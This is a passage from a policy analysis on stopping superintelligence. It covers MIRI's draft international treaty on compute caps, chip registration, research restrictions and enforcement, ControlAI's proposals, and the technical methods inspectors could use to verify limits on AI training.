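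Whether advance approval is better than proof in court depends on how common dangerous models are and how much delay costs. Suppose a dangerous model would do $1 trillion in damage, and that advance approval would stop four out of five such models while court cases would stop one out of five. Approval would then prevent an extra $600 billion in expected damage per dangerous model. If review delays every model at a cost of $2 billion each, that equals the cost of 300 delays, so approval is better only if more than one model in 300 is dangerous.

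These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. If the possible disaster is human extinction, $1 trillion is far too low, and requiring approval is worthwhile even if dangerous models are very rare. If the delay lets a more reckless developer build superintelligence first, $2 billion is also too low.

The FRONTIER Act is a compromise between the two approaches, since the Secretary can act immediately and a court can review the final order. Congress could improve it by requiring a judge to confirm any provisional order within a few days. Federal judges already issue temporary restraining orders that quickly in other emergencies. Lowering the compute threshold would matter more, because the Act's procedure, however fast, doesn't apply to models below it.

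Any of these bills could slow American companies while Chinese companies continued. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere, but the American pause could begin before any agreement was reached.

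## A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has studied the dangers of superintelligence for about two decades, has drafted an international ban like the one Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes fifteen articles under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government has the political will to adopt it, but they want a text to be ready if that changes.

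### What the draft would ban

Under Article I, each member promises not to develop superintelligence, to stop anyone in its territory from doing so, and to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop others. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors only have to count training operations, not test for that ability.

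Article IV sets the limits:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Up to 10^22** | No permission needed |
| **10^22 to 10^24** | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve in advance |
| **More than 10^24** | Banned |
| **More than 10^23, to retrain a model that predates the agreement** | Banned |

The cap of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. The cluster of 100,000 H100 chips in the earlier examples would pass it in about seven hours. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took roughly four times the cap to train. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, and compares a low cap to braking in fog when there is a cliff somewhere ahead.

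People could keep using existing models, including those trained far above the cap. The treaty could hardly stop them from using open-weight models, because anyone may already have a copy. The separate limit of 10^23 is meant to prevent major upgrades to these models.

For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer must let the coalition's staff examine its code and data, and may use only training techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must then approve the run in writing at the site. Either can refuse, so a Chinese official could block an American university's experiment. The coalition can also pause a run that shows worrying results, or make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Under Article XIII, it tests the finished models to learn whether the limits are still low enough.

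Because these rules apply to training, the Californian company that builds a model only for its own AI research would need permission before starting and could not exceed the cap.

### Why the limit is sixteen chips

Inspectors can't enforce a cap on training unless they know where the chips are. Article V requires members to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) and keep it in a facility open to inspection. Owners could keep their chips, though many small clusters would have to move to shared sites. Article VII adds continuous checks on how the chips are used, and operators must switch off any chips whose use the coalition can't verify.

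The number 16 comes from the time that an unregistered cluster would need to break the cap. At 40 per cent utilisation, its speed is

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second

At that speed, the cluster reaches 10^22 operations in 18 days but takes about five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, using the more cautious assumptions of 50 per cent utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast. The draft counts these less precise operations in full, so two years is the better figure for a regulator to plan with.

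Ten such groups of chips working together would need only about ten weeks. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they work on the same task, wherever they are, but inspectors would still have to find them. According to the paper, intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with 10,000 chips, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

Article V of the draft treaty gives members 120 days to register every cluster, but an appendix expects the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips to take up to two years. Under the paper's assumptions, a hidden cluster of 90 chips would perform 10^24 operations in a little over four months, so it could reach that total long before the search ended.

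### How a fixed cap erodes

All these times assume that training methods stay the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, whose lead author is Anson Ho, estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If methods become g times more efficient each year, then after t years a run of C operations achieves what C × g^t operations did at the start. With sixfold gains, after two years the cap of 10^24 allows what used to take

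10^24 × 6² = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

By then, matching the original 10^24 run would take a thirty-sixth of the computation, so the 16 chips that needed five years could do it in 50 days.

To keep the same protection, the coalition would have to cut the size limit for unregistered clusters sixfold every year. The limit would fall below a single H100 in less than two years. Within three years it would reach the capacity of home computers, since MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer machines. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

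The rate is very uncertain. Ho and his co-authors give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two- to sixfold, and the draft uses threefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers only how quickly developers reduce the computation needed for an existing capability. Despite the title, its author expects about twentyfold over the next year.

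There is also evidence that a cap would slow these gains. Some improvements help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that one such improvement helps more as runs grow, which can look like a steady flow of new improvements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023. Improvements that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and the rest contributed a factor of only 2.6, or about 9 per cent a year.

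These estimates lead to very different futures for the same cap:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10^24 operations match after two years | Time until they match 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| **1.09 times** | 1.2 × 10^24 | More than 50 years |
| **3 times** | 9 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| **6 times** | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 years |
| **20 times** | 4 × 10^26 | 1.5 years |

A figure of 10^26 is a useful comparison because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less compute. The cap would weaken by no more than a factor of 100 over a 20-year ban only if efficiency grew by about 26 per cent a year or less. Only the lowest rate in the table is that slow, and it may underestimate current growth because the data end before developers began training reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

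Under Article III, the head of the coalition's technical body can lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both accept it. Lowering limits also stops helping once a dangerous model fits on hardware that millions of people own.

### Restricting research

To slow AI progress, Article VIII of the draft treaty restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on training AI across many sites, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. The coalition sorts this work into a controlled category, which governments monitor, and a prohibited one, which members may not fund, teach or publish. Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, remains legal if it doesn't advance general abilities.

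Article IX requires each member to have an agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalises violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred may be critical. They are less confident about monitoring small groups that work on entirely new approaches with ordinary computers.

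Critics object to policing ideas, and the line between restricted and permitted research is hard to draw. Google researchers presented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017 as a better way to translate languages, so an official applying Article VIII might well have approved it as work on a specific application. Yet the transformer cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

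American law poses another problem. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy violates the First Amendment. A ban on AI research would raise that question again for university courses and for papers that thousands of people write every year.

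The paper concedes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but defends it because AI improves through both computation and better methods, so limiting one would still let AI advance through the other. It argues that a race is more dangerous than an overbearing state, because a race could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. That comparison is convincing only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon, because to anyone else the draft guarantees surveillance in exchange for protection against a remote danger. If a cap on computation really reduced efficiency gains to the estimated 9 per cent a year, governments could manage with far lighter controls on research.

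Events since 2025 have exposed a larger gap in the draft, which lets companies keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues assumed that this would not do much to advance AI research, but Claude already leads part of Anthropic's research and development. A handful of people could therefore use a legal model to do prohibited research, and counting human researchers would reveal little. Scher and colleagues did write that once models can substantially automate AI development, governments have to control their use as well as their training, which requires more invasive measures. The fifteen articles focus on training, so a version for December 2026 would need much stricter rules on use.

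### Who decides, and what happens to outsiders

An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would oversee the technical body and make the main decisions by consensus. The two countries most likely to build superintelligence would therefore each have a veto, even over an inspection of their own territory under Article X or a finding under Article XI that they broke the agreement. Other countries would have no veto. The draft's short-notice inspections are based on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a safer rule that an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. Copying this rule would require a larger council, since two members can't outvote each other.

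The treaty gives other countries strong reasons to join. Only members could own large clusters or the means to make AI chips. Article VI requires members to supervise chip production and generally to refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Members could also stop non-members from renting chips or using AI services over the internet. A country that joined could buy chips and use them under supervision.

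The draft treaty is this strict because a partial halt buys little time. The paper estimates that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint pause by the United States and China that left out everyone else would gain perhaps a couple of years.

A treaty doesn't normally bind a state that hasn't agreed to it. If India stayed out and trained a model above the cap with chips it already owned, it would have broken no promise, yet members could impose sanctions on it and, as a last resort, attack its data centre. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is a special case because few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections, which it accepts without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

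Article XV requires a state to give a year's notice before leaving the treaty. During that year, it must surrender or disable its registered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It remains open to attack after it leaves if it works towards superintelligence. The paper acknowledges that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The United States or China would be far harder to punish.

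### From an inquiry to an air strike

Articles XI and XII set out what happens when one member suspects another:

1. The suspected state acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
2. If this doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can gather evidence and order an inspection.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of chips, and call for sanctions.
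4. As a last resort, members can sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the facility.

A state can take the last step, an attack, without the Council's approval. It must have "credible evidence", state its aims publicly, and stop once the threat is over. It may not annex territory or try to change the target state's government. The Council reviews the attack only afterwards, when an attacker that sits on the Council could veto any criticism.

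In an emergency, a state can use force without trying other measures first. A government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month, and sanctions rarely change a government's mind that quickly. Scher and colleagues considered destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them, which might have extended the warning time to a decade or more. They rejected the idea because too much useful AI would be lost.

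Opponents fear that attacks to enforce the treaty could start a war. The draft cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the air strikes on Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025 as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Members promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but a nuclear power whose data centre was attacked would judge for itself whether the attack was justified. Intelligence can also be wrong, as it was about Iraq's weapons in 2003. The draft invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter, which protects self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but it is hard to count a training run as an armed attack. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version for the website of a book by two MIRI colleagues, says that its authors are "not well-versed in international law".

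MIRI replies that a state that understood the danger might attack a rival's project even without the agreement, and that the agreement would give it other options first. This is a good answer for two governments that already share the fear, because inspections and a deadline for explanations make a mistaken attack less likely. But it does little to answer a state that has never accepted the danger and could be bombed under an agreement made by other states.

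### ControlAI's proposals

ControlAI, a non-profit founded by Andrea Miotti, has campaigned for a ban since before the MIRI draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which Miotti co-wrote, also sets a level of training compute above which development must stop and borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. At the time, Miotti also supported a multinational consortium to bring advanced AI under democratic oversight. MIRI's authors reject joint development for now because they think an international laboratory would know no more than a company about how to make superintelligence safe.

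ControlAI published its main plan, *A Narrow Path*, in October 2024. The plan aims to prevent extinction for at least 20 years. It would restrict not only training compute but also particular abilities and uses, such as AI that improves other AI or can break out of its environment. This addresses the gap in MIRI's draft more directly, because it would restrict a model that automates AI research no matter how much compute it used. But inspectors would have to test for abilities, which is harder than counting chips.

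The two organisations also differ on sanctions. *A Narrow Path* calls for a response that is "coordinated rather than unilaterally imposed", whereas MIRI's Article XII lets a single state decide to attack. *Local Detours on A Narrow Path*, a critique of how the plan would work in China, notes that the plan relies on independent national agencies, oversight of companies and an international treaty for enforcement, but objects that it largely ignores the incentives of those who would have to enforce it. For example, a Chinese provincial official whose career depends on economic growth might not look very hard for violations at a local data centre. The same problem would affect the registration of small clusters under MIRI's draft.

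Miotti's recent writing has focused on persuading governments to act at all. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), he urged them not to wait for "another warning shot".

### Would anyone sign, and would it ever end?

The most obvious objection to the treaty is that no great power would agree to it. Trump has rejected even a voluntary slowdown, and the US Senate would have to approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues in reply that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That argument works only on governments that already believe the danger is large, as the earlier game showed.

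MIRI expects that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could change minds quickly, and proposes smaller steps in the meantime. The United States and China would first renounce AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels and warn each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. Rivals have made painful agreements before, as when the leading naval powers agreed in 1922 to scrap dozens of warships. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving that agreement, and the limits lapsed two years later. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher warns against treating such precedents as proof that an AI treaty would be normal or easy.

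The cap would also suit Beijing better than a limit on the rate of progress, which would preserve the American lead. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up this lead. But each country could keep the models it had already trained, so both would have a reason to build the strongest model they could before the agreement took effect. Serious negotiations might therefore speed up the race unless the two governments froze training during the talks.

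Others worry that the ban would never end. It has no expiry date, and either founding member could veto an amendment to relax it. The paper suggests lifting it once researchers have a several-year record of solving alignment problems and governments can prevent misuse. These conditions are vague enough that a government that benefits from the ban could keep declaring them unmet. Meanwhile, people would go without medicines and other inventions that more capable AI might have produced.

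Readers of *New report*, a post about the draft treaty on the forum LessWrong, debated whether the treaty has an exit plan. One replied that it creates a body with the power to change the rules, which is at least a procedure for ending the ban. Article XIV also requires a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues add that governments can shorten a long halt if alignment proves easy, while a five-year pause might end before anyone has solved alignment.

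Progress on alignment during a halt would depend on how much researchers could learn from existing models. If Amodei is right that these models already offer plenty to study, researchers could do much of the necessary work under the ban. But if the hardest problems appear only in more capable systems, researchers could not study them until governments relaxed the cap, which governments would have to do before knowing it was safe.

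## How inspectors could check a limit on AI training

A treaty like MIRI's works only if each side can tell whether the other has kept to the limit. Suppose two rival states agree that nobody may use more than 10^25 operations to train a model, and that each will admit the other's inspectors. One of them declares a site with 100,000 H100 chips. The inspectors have to find out whether anyone has used those chips to break the limit, and whether the state is hiding other chips.

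At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations a year, so 800 of them can reach the limit of 10^25 in a year. That is less than 1 per cent of the chips at the declared site. A developer could therefore break the limit with any 800 chips that inspectors overlook, whether they are in a secret building or in a corner of the declared site. Under MIRI's cap of 10^24, 80 chips would be enough.

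*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, divides the inspectors' job into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared sites did no other work, and that there are no undeclared sites. A careful cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations at a declared site but only 20 per cent at a hidden one, the cheat will use a hidden site, and the chance of detection will be roughly 20 per cent. In the earlier game, a penalty of 5 points would then just fail to deter racing.

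### Chip counts, logs and snapshots

The simplest check is an inventory. The host state lists the serial number of every chip, and inspectors visit to confirm that a random selection is there. Between visits, cameras and seals would reveal whether anyone had moved chips in or out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, also checks buildings for hidden rooms during construction, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres. An inventory exposes the size and layout of a site, which an enemy could use to plan an attack, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

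An inventory can't show what the chips are doing. For that, Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a paper named after a DeepMind language model, proposes a system of logs and snapshots:

1. At random moments, on average every ten days, each chip's built-in software copies the piece of the model in the chip's memory.
2. The software turns the copy into a hash, a short code that identifies the copy without revealing it, and stores the hash where the operator can't change it.
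3. The operator keeps a full record of each training run, including the code, the data, the settings and versions of the model saved along the way.
4. Inspectors visit randomly chosen chips, check them for tampering and read the hashes. The operator must then produce the training record that led to each one.

The random timing stops an operator from loading a harmless model just before a snapshot. A hash alone reveals nothing about the model, so the secrets are at risk only when inspectors check the training record. Several parts of Shavit's design are still unsolved. Many older chips lack the security features it needs, and there is no simple way to tell whether a chip is training a model or running something exempt, such as a climate simulation. Until there is one, states would have to leave some chips out of the system, and those chips count against the margin of 800.

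### Re-running part of the work

An operator could also hand over a false training record. To catch this, inspectors pick short stretches of the run and repeat the training from one saved version of the model to the next. If the record is true, each result should nearly match the operator's saved version, but not exactly, because small rounding differences between chips add up.

This method can detect almost any forbidden training, including runs that use banned data or methods, but it requires access to the operator's most valuable secrets. Shavit therefore proposes running the check on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides have examined and cut off from the internet. The operator loads the real data onto the cluster, where the inspectors' software checks it against the hashes and repeats the training, and the cluster outputs only a verdict.

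*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from Oxford, develops this idea into a neutral data centre that the two states would build and guard together. Inspectors could run secret tests there on the operator's secret model without either side seeing the other's material. The report lists a realistic plan for such a centre as work still to be done.

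### How many checks are enough

Inspectors don't need to repeat all the work. Suppose they divide a year's computation at the site into equal segments, and 1 per cent of the segments break the rule. A single random check misses the violation with a probability of 0.99, and 300 checks all miss it with a probability of 0.99^300. The chance of finding at least one bad segment is therefore

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent

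The number of segments inspectors must repeat depends on the share of bad segments and hardly at all on the size of the site. If each segment is 1,000 hours of work by one chip, a site with 100,000 chips running all year completes 876,000 segments. Repeating 300 of them would take 34 chips one year, so a small trusted cluster could check a very large site.

A run of 10^25 operations takes slightly less than 1 per cent of the site's annual capacity. Smaller runs are much harder to find:

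| Size of the forbidden run | Share of the site's yearly work | Chance that 300 checks find it | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10^26** | 7.9% | Over 99.9% | 37 |
| **10^25** | 0.79% | 91% | 377 |
| **10^24** | 0.079% | 21% | About 3,800 |

The calculation assumes that the list of segments is complete, that the operator can't predict which ones inspectors will choose, and that checking a bad segment always exposes it. If a check exposes a bad segment only half the time, the chance that 300 checks find a 1 per cent violation falls from 95 to 78 per cent. If the operator leaves the bad segments off the list, inspectors won't find them however many checks they make.

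A check may not always work. Shavit notes that researchers had already faked records that passed early versions of the test, and that nobody had proved any version secure. He suggests making operators commit to their code and data before a run starts, when they can't yet know what the snapshots will contain. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that cheaters couldn't be sure of passing.

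False alarms are a problem too. If each check wrongly flags an honest segment once in 1,000 times, a fully compliant site has a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks. Inspectors would therefore have to repeat a suspicious check before accusing anyone. Baker and colleagues recommend a gradual response that starts with a request for clarification and can lead to a closer investigation, a temporary pause of the chips or a partial penalty.

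Shavit uses the same mathematics to calculate how many chips inspectors must visit. To perform 10^25 operations in 30 days, an operator needs at least 3,800 chips at full speed, or 3.8 per cent of the site. About 95 per cent of those would save at least one snapshot in that time, so a randomly chosen chip has about a 3.6 per cent chance of holding evidence. Visiting about 63 chips a month, or 771 a year, gives inspectors a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one chip that does. For a run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations, 60 visits a year are enough. Running more slowly on fewer chips would barely help the operator, because inspectors would have more months to catch it.

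These figures apply to runs that eventually reach twice the limit, because a snapshot from before a run crosses the limit cannot prove a violation. To catch smaller violations, inspectors have to plan their visits as if the limit were half as high, which roughly doubles the number of visits. This is still feasible. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021, could detect runs of 10^25 operations anywhere in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100.

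### Accounting for all the work

Random checks can't find work that is missing from the list, so inspectors also have to show that the declared work used up the site's capacity. They could measure each chip's electricity use and compare it with what the declared work should need. Power readings have the advantage of revealing little about a model, but they are imprecise. At this site, 1 per cent of a year's work is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, so a 1 per cent error could hide a run above the limit.

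Even an honest operator would struggle to get the total right. In the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain that chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run that the operator declares as 10^25 operations might have taken 1.5 × 10^25. The extra 0.5 × 10^25 could be repeated calculations or a second, secret run. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors outside the chips are best suited to agreements in which a small undeclared share doesn't matter. Under a limit of 10^25 at a site this large, a small share would matter, so power readings could support the other methods but not replace them.

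### Watching and limiting the network

Inspectors can learn more from the data that chips exchange. A network tap, a device on the cables, records a random sample of this traffic, which inspectors compare with what the declared work should produce. The comparison could reveal false records and undeclared work. But taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the key, so they could also expose the model itself. Manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware around the chips before taps could record everything that passes between them.

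A cruder approach is to limit the traffic instead of reading it. Thousands of chips training one model must constantly share updates to it, whereas a small group of chips can handle each user's request and send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. One such group alone would need about six years to reach 10^25 operations.

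Inspectors could confirm the wiring with site visits and cameras, without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart think this may be one of the most effective methods if states need an agreement soon. Limits on the wiring would also restrict legal work, because images and video need far more capacity than text, and the site could no longer train large models of any kind. The method would work only as long as training needs fast connections.

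### Tamper-resistant hardware

Inspectors could use records produced by the chips themselves. Many chips already have secure boot, a feature meant to let them run only approved system software. That software could make each chip sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a result. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets one party run a test on another's model without seeing the model. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this for safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, according to Baker and colleagues.

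Such features would give the clearest view of what a chip has done, but a government that owns the chip can spend months attacking it in its own laboratory. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security chip with a laptop in 2020, and 55 flaws that came to light in 2024 in comparable Intel and AMD products. An inspecting state may also distrust the chip's manufacturer. Replacing insecure chips at the declared site with new H100s, at $30,000 each, would cost $3 billion. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million chips would cost $120 billion.

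A cheaper option is to keep the existing chips and lock each one in a sealed box with a small security processor. The processor monitors or restricts the chip, and the box destroys the chip if someone tries to open it. Its designers call this a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG. Because the security processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, the two sides could examine it more easily. However, a rival who gained control of the boxes could shut down a country's data centres. One safeguard is to require several parties to approve any shutdown.

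### Looking for hidden chips

Tamper-resistant boxes and network taps work only at sites that inspectors know about. To find hidden chips, inspectors can start with the factories. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants in the world that could make suitable chips in 2023. Inspectors could register each chip when it leaves the factory and track it through every sale until someone destroys it. Tracking would reveal manufacturers' output and customers, but no information about AI models. Scher and Thiergart consider tracking chips more reliable than searching for secret buildings.

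Chips that companies have already sold would be difficult to account for. If records covered 99 per cent of ten million chips, 100,000 would be missing from them, or 125 times the margin. Inspectors couldn't rule out a secret cluster from the records alone, even though the missing chips would not all belong to one cheat and many would be broken or in small businesses. Tracking exported chips electronically, which some American lawmakers want, would help mainly with new ones.

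Inspectors can use satellite images and data on electricity use to find large sites. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so a second site with 100,000 of them would need 70 megawatts for the chips alone, about as much as 60,000 American homes use. A thousand chips would need only 0.7 megawatts and could perform 10^25 operations in less than ten months. Governments already collect satellite images, which expose no trade secrets, but Scher and Thiergart warn that the images probably can't show whether a data centre is used for AI. A state could also disguise a building. These methods are good at detecting a second giant cluster, but not one just large enough to break the limit.

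Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other state's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them rather than from its own inspections. But spying can expose far more than an agreement requires. A government that reveals its evidence may also reveal its source, so other countries may have to accept an accusation without seeing the evidence.

Whistleblowers could expose a hidden site as well as false records at a declared one. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with contributing to Gemini. If each person who knows about a secret project independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of 287 people does so is 1 − 0.99^287, or 94 per cent. The chance falls to 26 per cent if 30 people know.

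This calculation assumes that each person decides independently, which is optimistic if a state selects loyal staff and watches them closely. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, anonymous reporting and financial rewards, with limits on what a whistleblower may disclose. They also warn that AI could let a project run with fewer people. This is already a practical concern, since Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research tasks. The people who build and maintain data centres would remain possible witnesses for longer.

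The methods reinforce each other even when each is weak. To hide a building from satellites, a state needs more builders and suppliers who know about it, and to tamper with chips, it needs engineers.

### What the main studies conclude

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods drawn from AI research and from nuclear and other arms control. It groups them by how much help inspectors need from the other state: none, permission to enter and ask questions, or rules about the chips. The grouping is useful because a government that suspects a violation may suddenly lose access and have to rely on the methods that need no help.

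Scher and Thiergart estimated how long different methods would take to prepare. Their figures date from late 2024 and assume serious government support:

| Method | Time needed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Counting and registering chips** | Under 1 year | Existing tools |
| **Keeping records of training runs** | Under 1 year | Existing tools |
| **Limiting traffic between groups of chips** | Under 1 year | Existing tools, new use |
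| **Satellite images** | Under 1 year | Already in use |
| **Re-running part of the work** | 1 to 5 years | Prototype |
| **Tamper-resistant boxes (FlexHEG)** | 2 to 5 years | Early development |

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation if they had to start immediately, but could after about five years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that companies can train a model across many sites with little loss of speed and that states use AI for secret military work. They expect new devices outside the chips to take perhaps only months to build and install, and new features inside the chips to take several years.

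Baker and colleagues reach a similar view by a different argument. They describe six layers of inspection, each of which could in principle complete all four of the inspectors' tasks. Three rely on technology (security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence). The human layers could start soon, though nobody knows how well they would work. A determined state could probably get around the technical layers until engineers solve a long list of problems.

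These conclusions differ partly because the studies assume different amounts of openness. Scher and Thiergart point out that access can replace technology. If a state lets inspectors read its code, they don't need sealed boxes or a neutral data centre. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* takes this furthest by proposing "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading companies of both countries, question staff, examine hardware and read internal messages, work logs and code. This proposal resembles Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, except that the evaluators would answer to a rival government.

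Whole-lab inspection could probably start sooner than anything that depends on new hardware. But each side would learn much of what the other knows about building AI, including methods that make training cheaper. That knowledge could help the weaker side catch up and would make a fixed limit easier to exceed in secret. Two governments would accept such inspections only if they feared superintelligence more than they feared each other. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules credible without exposing secrets.

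### Trials in 2026

Engineers have begun to build such tools. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo says it is testing network taps and the re-running of work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing is running a second trial on H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team there tries to defeat the inspection methods, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

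Lucid's trial is more informative, because a method that works with a cooperative operator may fail against a hostile one. Amodo, which is describing its own product, gives no results for either trial. A rack holds at most a few dozen of these chips, so the rack test is more than a thousand times smaller than the declared site. Neither trial yet involves a state using its full resources to cheat. A broader design by the researcher Naci Cankaya is at an earlier stage, and *If you can't trust then verify* says many of the design's parts still need extensive work.

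Little money had gone into the problem before then. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and $2 million to $10 million expected for related hardware in 2025. At $30,000 per chip, the total would buy fewer than 500 H100s.

### Training that looks like ordinary use

Training a model and using one both consist of simple arithmetic, so a chip's electricity use is weak evidence of which it is doing. An operator could make training resemble ordinary use by running it perhaps 20 per cent slower, which a government could easily tolerate. Scher and Thiergart propose letting inspectors read the code once while they record the power use of approved work. They would need to read the code again only if the power use changed. This limits how often the operator exposes its code, but a state could still try to show inspectors one program and run another.

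Reinforcement learning is harder to deal with, because much of it consists of a model attempting tasks, which is ordinary use of the model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that current prototypes would probably not slow this kind of training, because it needs little communication between servers. This makes the most promising of the quick methods, a limit on traffic between groups of chips, less effective.

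It also weakens the defence against false records, because operators can't commit to training data in advance if the model produces it during the run. And when inspectors see a model writing computer code, they can't tell whether it is for a customer or for training the next version. That may depend on what somebody does with the code later at another site. A treaty could avoid the question by counting all of a model's recorded attempts towards the limit, but then a popular product would use up its allowance by serving customers.

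Small sites can also work together, like the groups of 16 chips under MIRI's draft. If a treaty exempted sites with up to 200 chips, 50 such sites could together reach 10^25 operations in about a month. Shavit proposes treating all the world's sites as if they had one owner and sampling across them. This takes many more visits and requires a register of even small groups of chips. A size limit as low as MIRI's reduces the problem, but inspectors would have to visit far more places.

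### Military sites

A government that lets inspectors into commercial data centres will be much less willing to let them into those used for military planning or intelligence analysis. The United States and Russia let each other inspect their nuclear missiles, but an inspector can count missiles without learning their targets. Inspectors checking a training run, however, need to examine its code and data, which may themselves be secret.

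Exempting military chips would leave a very large gap in the inspection system. If the armed forces kept 5,000 of the 100,000 chips out of it, those chips could perform 10^25 operations in about two months. Exempting even 800 would use up the whole margin for error.

Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI hardware away from other secret equipment, so that inspectors can visit it without seeing anything else. They also want researchers to study data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could check before the armed forces moved them to undisclosed locations. The two states could limit each container to 128 chips, which could run existing models but would take at least about six years to perform 10^25 operations. Inspectors would then need a way to confirm that nobody had connected several containers, even though they wouldn't know where the containers were.

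## Controls on the export of AI chips

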